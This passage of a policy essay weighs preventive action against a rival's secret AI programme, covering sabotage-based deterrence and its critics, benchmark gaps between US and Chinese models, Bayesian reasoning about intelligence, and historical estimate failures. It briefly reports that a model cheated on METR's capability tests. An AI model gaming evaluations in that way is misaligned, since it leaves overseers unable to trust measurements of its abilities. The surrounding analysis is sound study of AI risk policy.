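The rule applies directly to an AI emergency. Suppose officials accepted the 10 per cent risk of losing control of their own AI that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, but wanted to bomb a rival over a 7.5 per cent chance of subjugation. If the two disasters were about equally bad, the officials would be accepting the larger risk for the sake of progress while treating the smaller one as intolerable. This inconsistency would be a strong reason to doubt their judgment, particularly when slowing their own project would reduce the larger risk without killing anybody.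 It would not prove that the bombing was wrong, since their mistake might be carelessness at home.

### What thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would forbid

In the running example, the credence in the threat is 0.075, so the measure is not allowed under either threshold, and it would still not be allowed if link (a) became certain. Officials would need a credence of about 0.79 in each of the three links to reach 0.5, and about 0.965 in each to reach 0.9.

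The table shows what happens if the officials repeat the inquiry described earlier, which detects 80 per cent of real threats and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases without one. The measure is the dangerous one, with a break-even credence of 0.10.

| Evidence | Credence in the threat | Expected value | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.075 | Do not act | Forbids | Forbids |
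| One positive result | 0.39 | Act | Forbids | Forbids |
| Two positive results | 0.84 | Act | Permits | Forbids |
| Three positive results | 0.98 | Act | Permits | Permits |

These figures assume that the inquiries' errors are independent, so inquiries by two agencies that rely on the same informant count as only one.

The second row shows the harm that a threshold would fail to prevent. If all 1,525 governments that received a positive result in the earlier example acted on it, they would prevent 240 subjugations and attack 925 countries that posed no threat. Under either threshold, none of them would act, so the 240 subjugations would take place. Someone who defends a threshold has to accept this on the ground that a state has a stronger duty not to attack innocent people than to protect its own people from others. That argument is easier to accept for some measures than for others.

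A fixed threshold makes no sense for intelligence collection, because a state would have to be highly confident before it could look for the evidence that might justify that confidence. A fixed threshold is also hard to defend for spending on a crash programme, since the taxpayers who fund it can vote the government out. Commandeering firms takes people's property, but the state can return it or pay compensation.

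Suspending safety rules is different, because compensation cannot help people who die in an accident. If suspending the rules would expose citizens to a serious risk of death, it seems reasonable to require that the threat be at least more likely than not. A small, temporary relaxation might require less certainty.

Sabotage covers very different acts. Corrupting a training run destroys a company's work but might not injure anyone, so a government could perhaps justify it on clear and convincing evidence, or on somewhat less if the damage was easy to repair. Attacking a power grid that also supplies hospitals should require nearly the same standard of evidence as bombing.

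The case for a high threshold is strongest for armed attack, which deliberately uses lethal force against people who had no say in the decision and whom nobody can compensate. But meeting the threshold would not be enough to justify an attack. The marksman was unsure whether the skier meant to kill, whereas the cleaners and night-shift technicians in a data centre may be innocent even if their government plans to subjugate the world. Even with a credence of 0.98 in the threat, the state would need a separate justification for killing them, such as a supreme emergency. A threshold of 0.9 would also probably rule out an attack until the rival had finished its system and made its hostile intentions plain, by which time the attack might no longer work.

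## What can be observed of a rival's secret AI work

Both the expected-value rule and a fixed threshold require officials to put a number on the threat. If the rival keeps its AI work secret, they must base that number on what they can observe from outside, such as chip shipments, new buildings, scientists changing jobs and the occasional intercepted message. The table matches these signs to the four links in the claim: (a) the system within a year, (b) decisive power, (c) hostile use and (d) a measure that works.

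| Sign | Links it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | (a) | The chips may be for ordinary cloud services |
| Power use | (a) | A data centre that serves customers also uses a lot of power |
| New data centres | (a), and (d) because they show what an attack could hit | The important work may be somewhere else |
| Staff movements | (a), and weakly (c) if scientists join a military institute | People also move for better pay |
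| Published models | (a), and partly (b) if tests cover skills such as hacking | The developer may have a better model that it has not published |
| Intercepted plans | Any of the four, depending on the plan | The plan may be a boast, a contingency or a deception |

Only the intercepted plans are likely to reveal much about (c), and they are the hardest to get. Link (b) would be difficult to establish even for a government with a spy in every laboratory. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney points out that it is far easier to track a rival's current work through espionage than to predict the effects of an unprecedented technology. A state could therefore know how far a rival has progressed and still misjudge what that progress would lead to.

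Chips are among the easiest signs to count, but they are only a loose guide to how capable a rival's AI is. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. An analyst who knew only the number of chips would probably have expected a much wider gap.

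### Sabotage as a deterrent

The deterrence strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, *mutual assured AI malfunction*, depends on reading such signs correctly. It is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power held back because the other could still destroy it after an attack. Under the strategy, if a state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate all others, its rivals notice and sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try, and the resulting stalemate might postpone superintelligence.

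They think the great powers are already close to this position. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. They write that a state would need only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state acts on its beliefs about a rival's unfinished project, rather than retaliating after a nuclear attack that is hard to miss, as it would under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes that state's project poses an unacceptable risk. A mistaken belief would have the same effect as a correct one, so the strategy works well only if states can observe one another accurately.

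Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a state might attack data centres that merely run consumer services. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely on spying alone. They model this on the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed flights showed that neither side was hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that an AI inspector might eventually examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether anyone there was creating a dangerous new model, though they admit that this idea is speculative.

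The strategy also needs a *red line*, a limit that a rival cannot cross without provoking sabotage. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. He expects this to take months and be noticeable from outside.

### Four problems with observation

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of a rival's AI work for deterrence to succeed, and he identifies four problems.

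The most visible signs of a rival's AI work may be poor measures of its progress. Chips, computing power and data centres matter, but so do new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, which satellites can't photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than leading American models required. Its developers attributed this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

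Secret work is also harder to observe if progress comes in sudden bursts, because a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it before anyone outside has a clear picture of what happened. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff" scenario, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A spy's report could easily take longer than that to reach a minister.

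Arnold also expects the work to be spread across many laboratories and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models. He thinks China can watch the United States more easily than the United States can watch China, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on counterintelligence. Chinese developers do publish models that anyone can examine, which gives American analysts some help.

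The last problem he raises is that watching a rival can itself cause a conflict. An agent who can find out how far the rival has got can often steal the work too, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. A rival that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its work and spread false reports that understate its progress.

These problems can lead a state to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines that American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States then sabotages the project and China retaliates. In his opposite example, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

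Arnold thinks the fear of missing a threat could push both sides to attack, even if neither wants a war. A state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better information or strike. If it waits and is wrong, it may lose everything. The rival knows this and must worry that the state will strike, so it has a reason to strike first. That gives the state another reason not to wait.

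In the running example, a slight fear of being attacked might be enough to make attacking first the better choice. The dangerous attack caused an expected loss of 4 and prevented one of 3, so it was worse than doing nothing by 1. Suppose it would also prevent a rival's strike on the state's own AI projects, which would be a loss of 20. If the chance of that strike is more than 5 per cent, attacking has the higher expected value, even though nobody has learned anything new about the rival's AI.

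But the example assumes that attacking first would protect the state. A strike on data centres would leave the rival's missiles and most of its hackers untouched, so it would probably make retaliation more likely. Arnold's spiral is a serious danger if leaders believe an attack would disarm the rival. If they realize it wouldn't, fear of the rival's strike gives them much less reason to attack.

### Critics and a reply

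*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) against general conditions for successful deterrence. A good red line is one that a rival has to cross to reach the forbidden goal, and that other states can see being crossed. MIRI thinks a red line at fully automated AI research would be about as late as possible and leave almost no margin for error. A rival could also approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

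Setting the threshold earlier creates a different problem, because AI abilities tend to advance together. A company trying only to build a better programming assistant will probably also improve its AI's ability to do AI research. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from outside, when even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task and often improve models considerably after the main training.

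MIRI also thinks the demand for inspections is circular. A state would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when the rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. The state could threaten something else the rival values, but MIRI expects states to resist such blackmail. MIRI would prefer red lines at an earlier and more visible stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These would be much easier to monitor but would also delay many of AI's benefits.

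On link (d), MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is unpredictable even without sabotage, which helps hide an attack. This unpredictability would presumably also make it hard for the attacker to know whether the attack had worked.

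Wildeford and Delaney, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raise similar doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that a state can see nuclear missiles coming and knows who fired them, but a rival might train an AI underground or spread the training across many sites. Even if the state could watch the whole project, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was. They also doubt that leaders would be confident enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it.

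In his later article, Delaney estimates probabilities for each step of the argument, with China as the state that might attack and the United States as the leader. He puts the chance at about 0.7 that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a chance of about 0.6 that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 0.6 that the United States would then back down. The probability that all three happen is therefore about 0.25.

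Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, also examine the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As their critics quote them, they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They also doubt that even a believable threat would stop a determined rival. The rival would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was attacked, so it might as well carry on.

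Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They prefer agreed escalation steps, discussions of red lines, and inspections over an unregulated race between fortified laboratories. They think a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

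They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would misread one another anyway. But a government that has threatened to sabotage dangerous projects is under pressure to act on poor information or lose credibility. A vague red line may make a rival more cautious, but the government still needs evidence to decide whether the rival has crossed it, and the vaguer the line, the easier it is to treat weak evidence as enough.

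Other RAND proposals would make states less dependent on watching their rivals, because a state that can survive a rival's breakthrough doesn't need to know as precisely when it will come. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurances along with resilience.

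### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Published models are the one sign that outsiders can examine directly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

CAISI used nine sets of problems in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the sets before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. It then analysed the scores much as a school might analyse an exam, treating each AI model as a student and each problem as a question. The probability that model *i* solves problem *j* is

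p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the problem's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and compares the release dates of American and Chinese models with similar ability. V4 was about as able as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given problem, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's. The gap varied by field. V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but in hacking it solved 32 per cent of the problems while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent.

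The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap in July 2026, using only cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the best Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

The newest figures are from November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, based on comparing the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts it at three to six months, and another estimate in the article is up to nine months.

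| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed | November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 months |

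The estimates in the table use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap first narrowed and then widened. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's results showed a widening gap in May, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant one. All the estimates put the best published Chinese models some months behind, and CAISI found the same when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025.

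A gap in months also doesn't show what a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a later Chinese model that had just reached the top of a well-known coding leaderboard. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome and measured how far it got towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on average and the leading American models 76.2 per cent (results summarized in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

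The testers also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. For link (b), such results are more useful than an overall gap in months because they concern an ability that could do harm. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are far from showing that a model could wreck a defended country's infrastructure.

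The gap between the two countries also doesn't show how close either is to a decisive capability. If a rival is six months behind, the leader could still be ten years away from that capability, or could reach it next week.

### What published models leave out

All these tests measure models that a developer has chosen to release. A company might keep a stronger model for its own research, delay its release until safety work is finished, or supply it only to the armed forces. A government project might publish nothing. The best published model therefore gives only a minimum estimate of a country's AI capability.

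American companies can hold models back too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between published models. If each country's best secret model were four months ahead of its best published one, the gap would be unchanged. If only China had a secret model four months ahead of its published one, an apparent gap of seven months would really be three.

Some facts make a large hidden Chinese lead less likely. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese AI companies publish their best models, and they have far less computing power than their American competitors. A secret programme would have to use some of that limited supply or find chips that nobody had counted. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China may find it harder to get ahead than to catch up, because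 it can't extract capabilities that American models don't yet have.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington still worry that China has a secret advantage the tests miss. She thinks this anxiety leads them to believe selective evidence that confirms it. They could be right, but every test leaves something out, so no test result could ever rule out such an advantage. Officials who share this worry should have to say what the advantage is and what signs it would leave.

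Even a model that anyone can test is hard to assess. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put the gap at eight months. DeepSeek chose which problems to report, and V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek left out. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese models can also behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

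An AI's ability is hard to measure even when its developer cooperates. METR, an American research organization, measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR could test that model directly, so analysts who estimate an unfinished foreign model's ability from its electricity use are unlikely to be more precise.

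### What finding nothing shows

Officials often search for a secret programme and find nothing. How much this should change their minds depends on how likely the search was to find a real programme. They may instead take it as proof that the programme doesn't exist, or dismiss it because the rival would hide its work anyway.

Suppose their credence is 0.10 that the rival has a secret programme well ahead of anything it has published. If the programme is real, there is a 70 per cent chance that it leaves a trace they will find. If it isn't, there is still a 5 per cent chance that they find something that looks like a trace, such as an unexplained shipment of cooling equipment. Imagine a thousand governments in this position:

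- For 100 of them the programme is real. The search finds a trace in 70 cases and nothing in 30.
- For the other 900 there is no programme. The search finds a false trace in 45 cases and nothing in 855.

In total, 885 governments find nothing, and 30 of them face a real programme. Their credence that the programme is real should therefore fall to 30/885, or about 0.034. If a real programme would leave a trace only 20 per cent of the time, 80 of the 100 real programmes would go undetected, and the credence would fall only to 80/935, or about 0.086.

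| Chance that a real programme leaves a trace | Credence after finding nothing | Credence after finding a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.034 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.086 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, a trace is equally likely whether or not the programme exists, so the search is useless and the credence stays at 0.10. The middle row shows that when a rival hides its work well, officials learn less from finding nothing and should also give less weight to a trace, because a larger share of the traces they find will be false.

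Officials need some basis for the 70 or 20 per cent. They could ask analysts to look for a project whose location the government already knows, such as one of its own, using only the methods they use abroad. Past searches for foreign weapons programmes might also help, though they made serious errors, both missing real programmes and reporting ones that did not exist.

If a second, independent search with the same 70 per cent chance of success also found nothing, the credence would fall to about 0.011. But a second satellite wouldn't help if the programme were in a tunnel, where satellites can't detect it.

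AI may be closer to the 20 per cent case than nuclear weapons were. According to a Modern War Institute essay, American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw other evidence. The first superintelligence will probably leave no comparable trace, according to the essay, and people are likely to recognize it only gradually.

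### When secrecy is evidence

A failed search is less reassuring when a rival hides its work better. In the example, better secrecy could leave officials' credence in a secret programme at 0.086 instead of 0.034, which is still below the 0.10 they started with. Finding nothing would raise their credence only if a country with a secret programme were less likely to show apparent traces of one than a country without. Officials who become more worried each time they find nothing have probably made a mistake.

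Secrecy can also be evidence of a dangerous AI programme. Officials can judge its strength with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A government that has always kept its defence research secret would do so with or without a dangerous AI programme, so the ratio is about 1 and the secrecy is almost no evidence either way.

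New concealment can be stronger evidence of a secret programme, particularly if it is costly, concerns advanced AI and has no obvious ordinary purpose. Suppose scientists at several laboratories suddenly stop publishing and move to a guarded site, while large deliveries of chips continue. Officials might think this has a 30 per cent chance of happening if there is a secret programme and a 6 per cent chance if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which would raise a credence of 0.10 that the programme exists to about 0.36.

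But concealment often has other causes. A company that buys restricted American chips has a reason to hide them even if it only wants to run a chatbot. A laboratory may tighten its security because a competitor stole its work. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects and make their progress difficult for an enemy to judge. They think this would be risky, but a state could adopt the strategy to deter an attack without planning one itself.

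The sabotage proposal has a problem, because a threat of sabotage gives even a peaceful rival a reason to fortify and hide its AI work. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that if a rival fortifies its work and refuses transparency despite earlier warnings, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. If the threat raises the chance of innocent concealment from 6 to 20 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.5, and concealment raises the credence in a secret programme only to 0.14. Refusing inspections that would reveal no secrets, and that the other side also accepted, would be stronger evidence, because a peaceful rival would have less reason to refuse.

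These differences can matter to the decision. In the running example, the credence in (a) was 0.30. Suppose it would be 0.75 if the rival had a secret programme and 0.25 if it did not. With a credence of 0.10 in the programme, these average to 0.30. If a good search finds nothing, the credence in (a) falls only to about 0.27, because most of it came from work officials already knew about. The credence in the whole threat falls from 0.075 to 0.067.

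If officials instead see the sudden move to a guarded site, and nobody has threatened the rival, their credence in the threat rises to about 0.107, just above the 0.10 at which the dangerous attack breaks even. If their own government has been threatening sabotage, the same move raises their credence only to 0.080, so they should not attack.

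## How past estimates of rivals' secret programmes went wrong

Historians can now compare some past government estimates of rivals' secret weapons with what the rivals were really doing. The famous errors include both overestimates and underestimates, and some were reactions to an earlier error of the opposite kind.

### The German atomic bomb

The United States built the first atomic bomb largely because of a false alarm. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Germany soon stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and it still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. Refugee scientists thought their former German colleagues were capable of building a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt, and by 1942 the fear of a German bomb was driving the Manhattan Project, a crash programme that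 cost about $2 billion. The Allies also attacked Germany's supply of heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying some of it, killing 14 Norwegians on board.

In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. German physicists had not even produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Americans had done two years earlier.

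Work in America continued anyway. Some officials suspected that the Germans had planted the papers, and the war with Japan was not over. Officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union, and they had already spent most of the money. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer that the Americans would not need to use their bomb now, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project around the end of 1944 because the reason for it had gone.

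The original fear of a Nazi bomb was mistaken, but acting on it may still have been reasonable, because such a bomb would have been a catastrophe and nobody in Washington in 1942 could have put its probability close to zero. The weak step was inferring from Germany's ability to pursue a bomb that it was making a serious effort to build one. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and funded the work modestly, while American officials looked at much the same physics and decided the opposite.

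According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence on the German nuclear project was ultimately "immensely successful" because General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept the intelligence effort under central control.

### The first Soviet test

Americans were much less successful at estimating Soviet progress. In War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Houghton lists three forecasts from the end of the Second World War. Intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in 1953, Groves predicted that they would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not yet heard about the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

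The United States had let its conventional forces shrink after World War II, partly because it expected to be the only nuclear power for years. After the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

Groves had based his forecast on a belief that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it. But the Soviets took uranium from occupied Germany and mined more in eastern Europe and Central Asia, and spies at Los Alamos gave them the design of an American bomb. Groves was in effect estimating how long the Soviets would need to repeat the American project, but they could skip some of its hardest steps.

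Houghton argues that estimates of the Soviet programme were worse than those of the German one mainly because no single office controlled the work on the Soviet Union. That can't be the whole explanation, since Groves ran the successful intelligence effort against Germany and still made one of the worst forecasts about the Soviets.

### The missile gap

Eight years later, in 1957, the Soviets surprised Washington again by testing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This time American analysts went on to overestimate the Soviet missile programme.

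| Date | American estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 ready to launch by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers now in place |
| **Actual number in 1961** | **About 4** |

US analysts had hardly any evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, so they estimated the number that Soviet factories could build and assumed that the Soviets would build about that many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, so Khrushchev had decided to wait for a better one. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates.

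American spy planes found no sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. People who believed in the missile gap could reasonably answer that the missiles were somewhere else. That answer became much weaker once satellites began to cover the rest of the country in August 1960, and within about a year the estimate of Soviet missiles had fallen sharply.

By then the missile gap had shaped policy. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960. He learned in his first year in office that the United States was ahead, but his government still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 was partly an attempt to catch up. A contributor to *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, writes that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet plans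 might be a reaction to American policy, including policy based on the estimates themselves. If a state overestimates a rival's AI programme and rushes to expand its own, it may give the rival a reason to build up to the level of the estimate.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. But after the Gulf War of 1991, defectors and inspectors revealed a programme that went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization", according to a document quoted in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. (The commission investigated American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction for President George W. Bush.) Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium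 and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

One of its methods used large electromagnets, which the Americans had tried in the Manhattan Project and abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts thought to look for it. Allied planners didn't know what some of the buildings were for, so they left important parts of the programme off their target lists during the war, and inspectors had to find and dismantle them afterwards.

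For the rest of the 1990s, American analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce material for a bomb once it restarted its programme. In 1997, six years after the war, they had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but they could not rule it out. The same estimate could therefore mean that Iraq was seven years from having the material or that it almost had it.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate for a government that was considering war. *Key Judgments* (King, 2003) reproduces the parts that the White House declassified, including a list of how confident the agencies were in their main conclusions. The table compares those conclusions with what investigators found after the invasion.

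| Conclusion in October 2002 | Confidence | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
| Iraq has missiles that break UN limits | High | Correct |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 |
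| When Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda if desperate | Low | He had none to use or share |

The agencies were therefore most confident about what Iraq had, which roughly matches link (a) in the AI example, the rival's progress. They were least confident about what Iraq would do, which matches link (c), hostile use. Low confidence means that they did not trust their own judgment about whether Iraq would attack, not that they thought an attack unlikely, and a government that intended to fight a preventive war needed that judgment more than any other.

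The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate because it thought the evidence was too weak to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to this, and the State Department correctly judged that they were probably for artillery rockets. Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of the same size and material in rockets.

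Most of the US agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Military intelligence officers did not vet him. CIA analysts trusted him because his story fitted what they already believed. Their superiors did not pass on serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims at the United Nations. The agencies also used reports from another man they had already identified as a fabricator.

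The British made similar mistakes. In September 2002, the government published a dossier to support its case for stronger action against Iraq. Lord Butler's inquiry criticized "over-reliance" on doubtful human sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). One source described spherical glass containers full of poison gas, and British intelligence officers found him credible even though they noticed that the containers closely resembled a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*. The political scientist Robert Jervis cites this detail from the report of a later British inquiry in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017).

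The Robb-Silberman commission accepts that analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors before and had not accounted for weapons he once declared. Only a handful of his advisers knew that he had destroyed his stocks. But the commission writes that better analysts would have been "less wrong" and would have told the government how little evidence they had. A government that requires a fixed level of certainty before going to war might then decide against it, even if its analysts still thought the weapons probably existed.

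Whether politicians pushed the analysts towards their conclusions remains in dispute. The commission found no evidence of it, and the analysts themselves denied it. Rovner (2012) argues that pressure from policymakers distorted the estimates by turning worst-case possibilities into firmer conclusions. Jervis takes a middle view, conjecturing that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote and stopped doing serious, unbiased work. Analysts in that position might truthfully say that nobody had told them what to conclude.

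### DeepSeek's R1

The surprise over the Chinese model R1 in January 2025 is the nearest thing to an example from AI. Many Americans had assumed that Chinese developers were well behind and that American limits on chip exports would keep them there. Within days of R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump described the model as a wake-up call for American industry.

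An article in The Cipher Brief, quoted by AI Frontiers, infers from officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had not done enough to warn them. The inference is plausible but weak. Officials may have ignored a warning, and outsiders can't check because the briefings are secret. Officials who missed something important also have a reason to say that nobody could have expected it.

DeepSeek was also more open about R1 than Iraq had been about its magnets. It released a preview of a similar model in November 2024, and in December it published a technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. If the agencies failed, it was probably because they paid too little attention to this public material, and more spying would not have corrected that.

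Some people then made the opposite mistake and overestimated China. They took a figure of about $6 million from the V3 report as the cost of catching up with America, but it covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. R1 was an impressive model, but it did not put China ahead, and later tests still found the best published Chinese models months behind. It was wrong to think that China was two years behind before R1, and also wrong to think that it had drawn level with America a week later.

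### Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had begun to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months.

In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. In June Trump said she was wrong. Gabbard then said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to.

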